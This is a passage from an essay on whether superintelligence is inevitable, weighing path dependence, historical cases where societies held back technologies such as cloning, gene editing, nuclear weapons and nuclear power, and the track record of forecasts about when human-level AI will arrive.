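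Determinists will reply that Mexico City now has wheeled vehicles, and that the geared machines and the concrete came back. Drago answers that if the thesis sets no time limit, it becomes unfalsifiable, because anything still missing just needs more time. He adds that much of what eventually arrives spreads from other societies. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, so the carts' arrival doesn't show that Mesoamericans would have built them. He also suspects that defenders of the thesis judge a technology's importance by whether people developed it, and so conclude that one nobody developed can't have offered a decisive advantage.

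He is right about the version without dates, but history could refute a more specific version of the thesis. Someone could name a capability and its prerequisites in advance, then predict that every society with those prerequisites will acquire the capability within, say, 500 years. That prediction would fail for cheap wheeled transport in Mesoamerica, unless draft animals count as a prerequisite. It would do much better for farming, which people began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age. A claim that holds for farming but not for carts is a useful generalization with exceptions, and Barnett and colleagues need something stronger.

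### When early steps fix the outcome

Barnett and colleagues compare invention to evolution, in which vertebrates and octopuses separately developed similar eyes, each with a lens, an iris and a retina. In vertebrates, though, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerve fibres run behind the retina. This early difference in wiring has persisted in both lineages for hundreds of millions of years.

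Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early and sometimes accidental steps fix which of several possible outcomes people reach. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how it could happen in a market. Suppose new users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A by 10 points, and half prefer B by 10. Each technology also becomes one point more attractive with every user it gains, because more people know how to repair it or make parts for it. Arthur called this increasing returns.

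At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves back and forth at random. But once A is more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so B never gains another user. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 10 users ahead. In this example one technology takes over for good after 121 users on average. Each has an even chance of winning, so people could predict that a single standard would win but not which one.

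The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose A gives its first user 10 points and each later user one more than the last, while B gives its first user 4 points and each later user three more than the last. The first user picks A, which makes A even better for the next user, so everyone picks A. If they had all picked B, the fifth user would have had 16 points instead of 14, and the difference would have grown with each later user.

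In 1985 the economic historian Paul David gave the standard example of a design that outlived the problem it was meant to solve, the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that it dated from the 1870s, when typewriter makers had to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed soon covered the cost of retraining.

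The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The Navy tests were badly controlled, Dvorak may have been involved in them, and a later government study found no gain from retraining. They also objected more generally that if a better technology is losing only because it started badly, somebody can make money by rescuing it. In the example above, it would take 6 points to persuade the first user to choose B and 3 to persuade the second. The third would find the two equally good, so a token payment would be enough, and everyone after that would choose B without payment. Compared with a world where everyone picked A, the fifth, sixth and seventh users alone would gain 12 points, so an investor who could collect those gains would have a good reason to pay the early users.

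Their objection makes it doubtful that markets often get stuck with something much worse when a clearly better alternative exists. The objection is weaker when nobody can profit from the alternative's later gains, or when nobody knows how good it would become. It also doesn't show that technologies had to take the particular forms they did. If QWERTY and Dvorak's layout are about equally good, efficiency can't explain why billions of people use QWERTY.

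### Whether, when, in what form and in what order

The historical evidence that people will invent something is strongest when the capability is widespread, the use is obvious and many people are looking for it. Someone was going to find a way to smelt aluminium cheaply, and Hall and Héroult did so independently in 1886. But the record can't show that people eventually make every possible invention, since it contains only those that somebody made. Cases like Hall and Héroult's also don't show what would have happened if everyone able to do the work had agreed not to.

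Delays of centuries were common when few people did research and news travelled slowly. Delays today are probably much shorter for anything that many well-funded teams want, but not for an idea that nobody thinks is important.

The form of inventions and the direction of research are less inevitable. After the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, their citations of enemy work fell by 85%, and Clancy describes evidence that the topics of the two sides' papers grew further apart each year. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians had the same mathematics to discover but explored different parts of it. The American Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

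A method published in one country is now available everywhere within hours, so few inventions will vanish as the Greek gears did. But everyone can also follow the same early choice, with no separate civilization to try another. If the first successful approach to superintelligence attracts most of the money and talent, as in Arthur's model, its peculiarities could last a long time.

People can also change the order of inventions, within the tree's limits. Drago notes that people can make bigger shields before anyone makes bigger arrows, and can build defences against cyberattacks before the attacks come. He cites wind and solar power, which governments subsidized for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. On Arthur's account, each subsidized installation made the next one cheaper, until the technology could spread without help.

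The order of events can matter a great deal even if the outcome is fixed. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, calls himself a technological determinist but objects to the metaphor of the stream in the valley. He says that Britain's colonies were all going to become independent eventually, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, a world that learned to control powerful machines before it built a superintelligence could have a very different future from one that built the superintelligence first, and we can't tell from the history of invention which will come first.

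## Evidence from technologies that were held back

To learn whether people can decide not to build something they are able to build, we have to look beyond the history of invention to cases of restraint, meaning deliberate decisions to delay, limit or forgo a feasible technology. Barnett and colleagues accept that such cases exist. They say that people can restrain a technology if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or if the technology would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. But if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides, they expect attempts to prevent it to fail, although governments may still delay it or regulate its use.

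"Quick", "overwhelming" and "substitute" are vague, so Drago's worry about judging a technology's importance in hindsight applies here too. A fair test requires judging the advantage by what people could see at the time, before checking whether the restraint held.

### Cloned and edited children

Two of the cases are directly relevant to posthumans. Cloning could produce more people with unusual abilities, and editing embryos is the most direct form of biological enhancement.

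Human cloning became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Nobody has shown that a cloned human embryo can grow into a healthy baby, but a skilled team could probably try, though many of the pregnancies would fail.

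Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. A 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding, and the United States has no federal statute against cloning a person, though several states do. In 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a sect that believes aliens created humanity, claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered DNA evidence. A clone would look like any other child, so a secret success would be hard to detect, and we can say only that no birth has been verified in about thirty years.

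Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to deliver a meaningful advantage. This is reasonable, since a government that cloned its best physicist would wait 25 years for an adult who might choose another career. But hardly any parents wanted a clone either, so people gave up little by forgoing cloning, and the case is weak evidence for either side.

Many more people want heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries prohibit it by law. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He said he had made them resistant to HIV. A journalist had found the experiment in a register of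 clinical trials shortly before his announcement, but the girls had already been born. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan and had not stopped it. The rules did not prevent the experiment, but a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for it, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

Companies are now trying to change the rules on editing human embryos. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Cathy Tie, who runs Origin Genomics in New York, describes taking stem cells from donated embryos to find out which editing tools correct inherited defects safely. Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from even considering experiments that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. NPR also names a competitor, Preventive, in San Francisco.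 Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names a third company, Bootstrap Bio, and reports that Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out.

The science of embryo editing has improved but isn't ready. Hunt describes two new studies of base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. It damaged chromosomes less than CRISPR-Cas9 does, but in some embryos the edit took effect in only some of the cells, and both teams found changes to genes they hadn't targeted. Dietrich Egli, who led one of the studies, says researchers have climbed a few steps of a long stairway.

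Genome editing only partly fits the rule. A nation would wait a generation for any advantage, and most couples have a substitute, because clinics can test embryos and implant one without the harmful gene. But the substitute doesn't work for every couple, and those it fails would get the benefit they want, a healthy child, in nine months. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, whose children could inherit a mutation that leads to bowel cancer. After several rounds of IVF they had one healthy embryo, and they lost that pregnancy.

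A slow advantage puts less pressure on rival nations and firms, which Barnett and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't deter parents. Embryo editing might also be cheap. Before he co-founded Preventive, the scientist Lucas Harrington estimated that it could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark. American clinics already help produce about 96,000 IVF babies a year, so much of the equipment and skill exists. The law professor R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which couples travel to countries with looser laws. If restraint fails here, it may well be because a few clinics have willing customers, even without an arms race.

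### Weapons that most states don't have

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control technology, because no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful. They point out that many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop proliferation.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If nine of those programmes produced today's arsenals, the other 71% to 76% did not.

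*On Inevitability* uses the same history to argue that the spread of nuclear weapons once looked more inevitable than superintelligence does now, since even Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted them. Sweden began work on a bomb in the 1940s and had the industry to finish it, but gave it up in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Switzerland began its studies in 1945 and didn't formally close the project until 1988. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990.

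A defender of the rule can say that American protection was a substitute for these states. That is plausible for West Germany and Japan, and historians think Swedish leaders also counted on American help in a war, although Sweden was neutral. But if an ally's promise can replace the most powerful weapon ever made, diplomats can create substitutes, and the rule becomes advice about what to offer a state in return for restraint.

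Inspections have a mixed record of detecting secret nuclear weapons programmes. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites for years without finding its programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration, but the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

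The nuclear case is also limited evidence, because the states able to build the first bomb never agreed that nobody should build it. Restraint began after several countries already had the bomb, and it kept others from acquiring one.

The American decision to give up biological weapons fits the rule, but the Soviet decision to keep them is harder to explain. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, partly because American nuclear weapons already deterred attack. Germs are also slow and hard to aim, and can infect the side that uses them. Barnett and colleagues would predict Nixon's choice, since there was a substitute and no overwhelming advantage. But the Soviet Union had the same substitute, a vast nuclear arsenal, and made the opposite choice. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme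 until it employed tens of thousands of people.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force. A treaty can therefore seem to be working for a long time while one of its main parties violates it.

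Mirror-image bacteria are a much newer case, and nobody can build them yet. Life's molecules are nearly all of one handedness, and a mirror bacterium's would be of the opposite one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to digest it. Some of them had been working towards creating one, which they thought was at least a decade away, but they recommended that nobody do so. Not building them gives up only modest benefits, since chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell. The rule therefore predicts that restraint will be easy, but that prediction has been tested for less than two years, and not yet on anyone able to build one.

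### Nuclear power and the making of a substitute

Nuclear power is the case that Barnett and colleagues explain best. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares how four countries treated it. France embraced it after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring it back, 94% of voters rejected the plan. Germany decided to phase it out after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut its last reactors in April 2023. *On Inevitability* is wrong to call nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere, since France still relies on it and China and India are each building ten or more reactors.

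The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, and companies almost stopped ordering new ones.

AI Impacts estimates that under better rules Americans could replace a fifth of their electricity with nuclear power costing $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. This would save about $16 billion a year, which is only 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, so coal is a good substitute for nuclear power from the bill payer's point of view. It is a worse substitute once we count air pollution, because replacing that much coal would also prevent around 20,000 early deaths a year. In Germany, closing half the nuclear plants added an estimated $3.4 billion a year in operating costs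 and climate damage and caused about 1,100 deaths a year, while saving $0.2 billion on waste and accident risk. Voters and governments can evidently hold back a technology despite large losses of money and life, at least when those losses are spread thinly or go unnoticed.

The price gap was also partly a result of the restraint. As Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, explains, a technology usually gets cheaper by a constant fraction each time the total amount ever built doubles. If that fraction is r, the cost after n doublings is

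C × (1 − r)ⁿ,

where C is the starting cost. Nuclear power followed such a curve until about 1970. Then countries built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and high costs gave everyone another reason not to build.

Governments can use the same curve to steer technology, as they did with the wind and solar subsidies that Drago cites. With r at 20%, ten doublings cut the cost by 89%. Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, not close to half as Drago says, and much of that third came from dams. The subsidies created a real competitor to fossil fuels but have not yet driven them out, and the world was still burning record amounts of them in 2024.

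This is a problem for Barnett and colleagues even if their rule is true. If restraint works where there are good substitutes, and people can deliberately develop substitutes, then how far people can restrain a technology depends partly on whether they choose to fund substitutes for it.

Drago wants to apply this to AI by developing systems that help people with their work rather than replace them. He thinks this should be done now, while ordinary people still have the wages to create demand for such tools. Barnett and colleagues have a strong reply, which is that a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. A kettle works the same whether its electricity comes from coal or sunlight, but an employer who wants to stop paying wages will not see a better-equipped employee as equivalent to a robot. Subsidies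 would have to make up for that difference as well as cover the cost of development.

### Controls that leaked

Barnett and colleagues also list controls that failed. Catholic monarchies used licences and censorship against the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs out.

Britain restricted the export of textile machines from the 1770s until 1843, and barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left in 1789, and helped set up a spinning mill in Rhode Island, which made the breach public. The controls may have slowed Britain's competitors, but they did not stop the industry from spreading abroad.

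In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann wrote a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated Zimmermann for three years and never charged him. In 1995 his publisher printed the program's code as a book, which people could legally carry out of the country and scan. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave officials a way to listen in. Hardly anyone wanted it, and the project had ended by 1996. Most of the export limits were gone by 2000.

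Both technologies gave their users a quick advantage, so both failures fit the rule. But the controls could equally have failed because Britain went on using its machines and the United States its ciphers, and each tried only to keep them from others. A foreign manufacturer had no reason to think spinning machines were dangerous when Lancashire was full of them. The failures are therefore poor evidence about a ban that would bind the countries imposing it. They are better evidence that a design is hard to contain when it fits in one person's memory or a single file, because a government then has to stop every leak.

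### The cases side by side

| Technology | Who could build it | Gain forgone | How breaches came to light | How long restraint lasted | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cloning | Probably a few skilled laboratories | Copies of chosen people, after decades | No verified breach; one unproven boast | About 30 years | Forgone |
| Heritable genome editing | Gene-editing teams with access to IVF | Healthy children where screening fails; perhaps enhancement | A journalist and the scientist himself, after the births | Since the tools appeared in the 2010s, with one known breach | Delayed |
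| Nuclear weapons | Several dozen states | A deterrent of one's own | Inspections, a war, a test explosion | Since the treaty took effect in 1970 | Limited to nine states |
| Biological weapons | Most states with a drug industry | Cheap mass killing, hard to aim | An accident and defectors | Since 1975, with a Soviet breach of 17 years | Limited |
| Nuclear power | Most industrial countries | Cleaner and sometimes cheaper electricity | Power stations are hard to hide | Italy since 1990, Germany since 2023 | Limited to some countries |
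| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Some research and perhaps drugs | None known | Since 2024 | Untested |
| Textile machinery outside Britain | Foreign workshops with British know-how | An industry of one's own | Mills opened abroad | About 70 years | Delayed at most |
| Strong encryption outside the US | Any good programmer | Private messages and secure trade | Open publication | Until 2000 | Control failed |
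| Fossil-fuel power, through subsidized substitutes | Nearly every country | The money spent on subsidies | No ban to breach | Since the 1970s | Limited slightly |

The table contains no clear case in which everyone able to build a quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable technology agreed to forgo it before anyone had it, whether or not the agreement held. The rule fits the easier cases fairly well, where there was a substitute or little hurry, though it doesn't explain the Soviet germ programme. Superintelligence is supposed to be the harder kind of technology, so applying the rule to it is an extrapolation that may be right but that the record has not tested.

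### How researchers chose their cases

Two projects have tried to study restraint more systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. Its researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then picked promising ones and answered a standard set of questions about each. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* records the main actors, the value given up, the period and an explanation for three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Human genetic engineering is on a longer list of cases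 that the project had not investigated.

The challenge trials are the most interesting case for the rule, because the advantage would have come quickly and nothing else could have recovered the lost time. Korzekwa says they might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Companies did not run them, and ethics boards would have been reluctant to let them. AI Impacts estimates the loss at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives, though Korzekwa gives a more cautious estimate of "billions or trillions of dollars" and many thousands of lives.

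Whether this counts against Barnett and colleagues depends on who would have gained. An earlier start would have helped the public, but it might have earned little for a company that could already sell every dose it made. Geoengineering raises the same problem. Korzekwa estimates its benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at a thousandth of that, but the whole world would share the benefits, whoever paid. He considers uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

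The definition also leaves out restraint motivated by self-interest. A company that declines to build a machine because the machine might kill its own staff isn't resisting a temptation in this sense. That kind of restraint ought to be easier, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as some people fear, it is the kind that matters most.

Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that were held back, though he says many still need much more analysis. His essay groups examples by apparent cause, and some didn't involve a decision to hold back. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, seemingly because nobody had thought of it. For centuries the English neglected mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other examples are closer to restraint, such as the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a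 bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built.

Deciding why a technology was held back takes judgement, and researchers can disagree. Verfassungsblog lists Project Excalibur, an American plan for a space-based missile defence, among weapons that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts places it with uninvestigated cases, not with the technologies it classes as "resisted temptations". The project also had serious technical trouble, so it is unclear how tempting it was to continue.

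Neither project can show how often restraint works, because both looked for technologies that people had not pursued. To estimate that rate, someone would have to list the technologies that people seriously tried to stop, without knowing the outcomes, and then check what happened to each.

### What the record leaves out

Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that we probably underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because weapons that were built are much better known than those that nobody built. Suppose governments considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 40 and gave up 60. If historians know about all 40 but only 20 of the others, they will conclude that restraint succeeded a third of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

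But some of the 60 would never have worked. If half of them were technically hopeless, governments showed restraint in only 30 cases out of 70, or 43%. Maas recognizes the problem but thinks people more often make the opposite mistake, dismissing a real decision to stop as an admission that the technology was impossible. Settling the question requires archival research on each case. Electric cars show how hard this can be. Maas says they lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but buyers who wanted to tour also had good reason to worry about the batteries.

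Restraint that has held so far may still fail later. No human clone has been verified in thirty years. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would last that long 74% of the time, but one with a 9.5% chance would still do so about one time in twenty. The record alone therefore can't quite rule out a rate as high as 9.5%, at which the ban would probably fail within the next seven years. Anyone who thinks the true rate is much lower needs other reasons, such as the lack of demand for clones.

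One respected person can undo a norm that people follow to keep the good opinion of a small community. Geoengineering research was close to taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold two years later.

### Where AI fits

AI shares features with each group of cases. At present the most capable systems need huge data centres and scarce chips, which makes them more like nuclear weapons than encryption. *On Inevitability* adds that so few people can advance the frontier that they keep moving between the same companies. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if powerful AI still needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment. But inspectors can recognize a reactor under construction, whereas a data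 centre training a dangerous system may look just like one updating a search engine.

A finished AI system is a set of files. If someone publishes or steals them, recalling them would be like trying to recall the encryption program PGP, although running the system may still take a lot of hardware. Controls on chips and data centres therefore have better precedents than controls on software already in circulation.

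The comparison with cloning and gene editing is less encouraging for people who favour restraint. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that people have found it easier to give up a technology unilaterally when its development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or absent in AI. Companies can sell each improved model, and Korzekwa expects them to keep more of the value than the builders of nuclear plants could. The warning about mirror bacteria came when only a few laboratories were working towards them, whereas AI already has a large body of research and many people who have staked their careers on it.

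Norms and regulators might still do a lot to hold AI back. Korzekwa observes that regulators are blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, which helps explain how they can block technologies worth billions. He doesn't know whether AI regulators would face the same incentives. He also thinks the world would be much safer if people came to see building AI against the rules the way they now see building an unlicensed nuclear reactor.

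Preventing a posthuman future may also require more complete restraint. A country that halves its number of nuclear plants roughly halves the danger from them. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system, by contrast, might endanger everyone. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine states was a considerable achievement when people had feared 25, but limiting superintelligence to nine owners would not prevent a posthuman future. Everyone would have to forgo it, and the only technology in the table that everyone has forgone despite perhaps being able to build it is human cloning, which few people wanted.

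A claim that superintelligence is inevitable by 2040 is easier to refute, because a delay past that date would be enough. Britain's controls on machinery exports stayed in force for about seventy years, though they didn't keep cotton mills out of America. A ban on superintelligence would have to last only fourteen years, but it would have to stop every group able to build it.

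## The record of forecasts about machine intelligence

How long a ban on superintelligence would have to last depends on when someone would otherwise build it, which people have been trying to predict for about sixty years. In a passage that Vinge quotes, I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but one miss is weak evidence against Good's judgment, since he had allowed almost an even chance of being wrong. There are now enough later forecasts to see which kinds tend to be accurate.

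### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's curve

The thirty-year period in Vinge's first forecast ended in 2023. His more specific forecast runs from 2005 until the end of 2030, and nobody built a superhuman intelligence before that period began. Even if nobody has built one by the end of 2030, it will be hard to say how wrong Vinge was, because he said only that this would surprise him.

Vinge expected that if he was wrong, hardware performance would start levelling off in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, because of heat. Engineers responded by running many processors side by side, which suits neural networks, and the computing power available for AI kept growing. Someone who checked only clock speeds in 2008 would have wrongly concluded that hardware performance was levelling off.

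So far he seems to have been wrong to think that improving human intelligence through networks and better interfaces was very likely a much easier route than building AI. AI has since advanced much faster than brain interfaces, although he also counted a person with a good workstation as a step toward improved human intelligence.

As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the view that successive technologies keep progress exponential even though each one levels off. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity, which he saw as a merger of human and machine intelligence, to occur in 2045.

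He estimated how much computing the brain does and extended the curve of computing power per dollar until it reached that level. Because the curve is exponential, even a bad estimate of the brain shifts the date only modestly. If computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of a thousand shifts it by ten years. A mistake about the doubling time can shift it more, since thirty doublings take 30 years at one a year and 45 years at one every eighteen months. The bigger problem is that the curve predicts only when the hardware will be available, and someone still has to find software that makes it intelligent.

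Kurzweil also applied the law to the whole history of the universe, plotting the first chemical structures, life, brains and human technology on one curve. His critic Modis had supplied much of the data. Such a plot depends heavily on the choice of events. People know far more about recent events than ancient ones, so the milestones on almost any list will seem to come faster toward the present. The hardware trend is better evidence, because engineers recorded it as it happened.

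Neither of Kurzweil's dates has arrived. Several forecasters now give dates close to 2029, so his forecast for that year looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005, but getting the date right would not show that his reasoning was right.

### What the surveys asked

Bostrom rejected arguments from curves like these. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he relied on surveys of experts, including one for which he and Müller collected answers in 2012 and 2013 and which they describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The typical respondent gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Fisher and Severini report that only 31% of the people asked replied, and that about 68% of the replies came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. They suspect that many respondents already shared the ideas of Vinge and Kurzweil, in which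 case Bostrom was partly relying on the arguments he had rejected.

AI Impacts, which also ran the project on resisted technologies, surveys a broader group, writing to every researcher it can reach who has published in leading AI venues. According to its *FAQ*, it pays people to respond and keeps the invitation vague so that it doesn't hear mainly from those with strong views. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

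AI Impacts asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. A different group, the Forecasting Research Institute, runs a regular panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It asked them in April and May 2026 about a commercial system that:

- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
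- costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system. At the end of 2024, the forecast was about 2031, so it moved later by more than a year during a period of rapid progress in AI.

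| Asked in | Who answered | Event | Even chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | About 170 researchers | Human-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 authors of AI papers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 authors of AI papers | The same | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | The same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors of AI papers | The same | 2042 |
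| April–May 2026 | A panel of AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| July 2026 | About 1,900 Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Over eight years, the AI Impacts date moved 19 years earlier, mostly between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. A forecaster who has taken full account of the evidence should not expect their next revision to go in one direction rather than the other. Three moves in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers were slow to react. The evidence for this is weak, however, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

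The wording of the question matters even more. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines could automate every occupation, and the forecast was 2098, 56 years later than the forecast for every task. The two dates should have been close, because occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts assigns many of its questions at random, so individual researchers need not have contradicted themselves. It says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but considers them better than the unstated guesses that policymakers would otherwise rely on.

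Experts also disagree widely about narrower events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

When answers differ this much, a single forecast date depends on how analysts combine them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that AI Impacts' respondents each give three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an event by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. Analysts could report either the average, 40%, or the median, 20%.

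The panel's 2050 is also easy to misread. The median expert gives 2050 a 50% chance only if AGI comes before 2100, and gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The 75% date is 2065, which gives 60% overall. The real even-chance date therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since the two medians may come from different people.)

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The panel's definition is much more demanding, so someone could consistently believe that AGI exists by Cybernews's definition and is decades away by the panel's.

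### Trends, milestones and social effects

Forecasters have done best when they extended a measured trend. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers' combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

When forecasts about machine intelligence are wrong, they are often too cautious. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the longest software tasks that a system can complete at a given success rate, judging length by how long a skilled person would take. In April 2026 the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the record at the end of the year, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR posted a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

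The same experts gave 2030 as the even-chance date for eight-hour tasks. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours by the middle of 2030 would mean doubling about every three years. The experts were therefore predicting that the trend would break, though some of them may have had good reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown.

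Even a good trend can continue past the point where its measure is reliable. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos had already reached about 16 hours at 50% success.

Dating a milestone is harder than extending a trend, because the forecaster also has to know what level of performance the milestone requires. People have erred in both directions. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that beating the top players might take ten years, and a program did it two years later.

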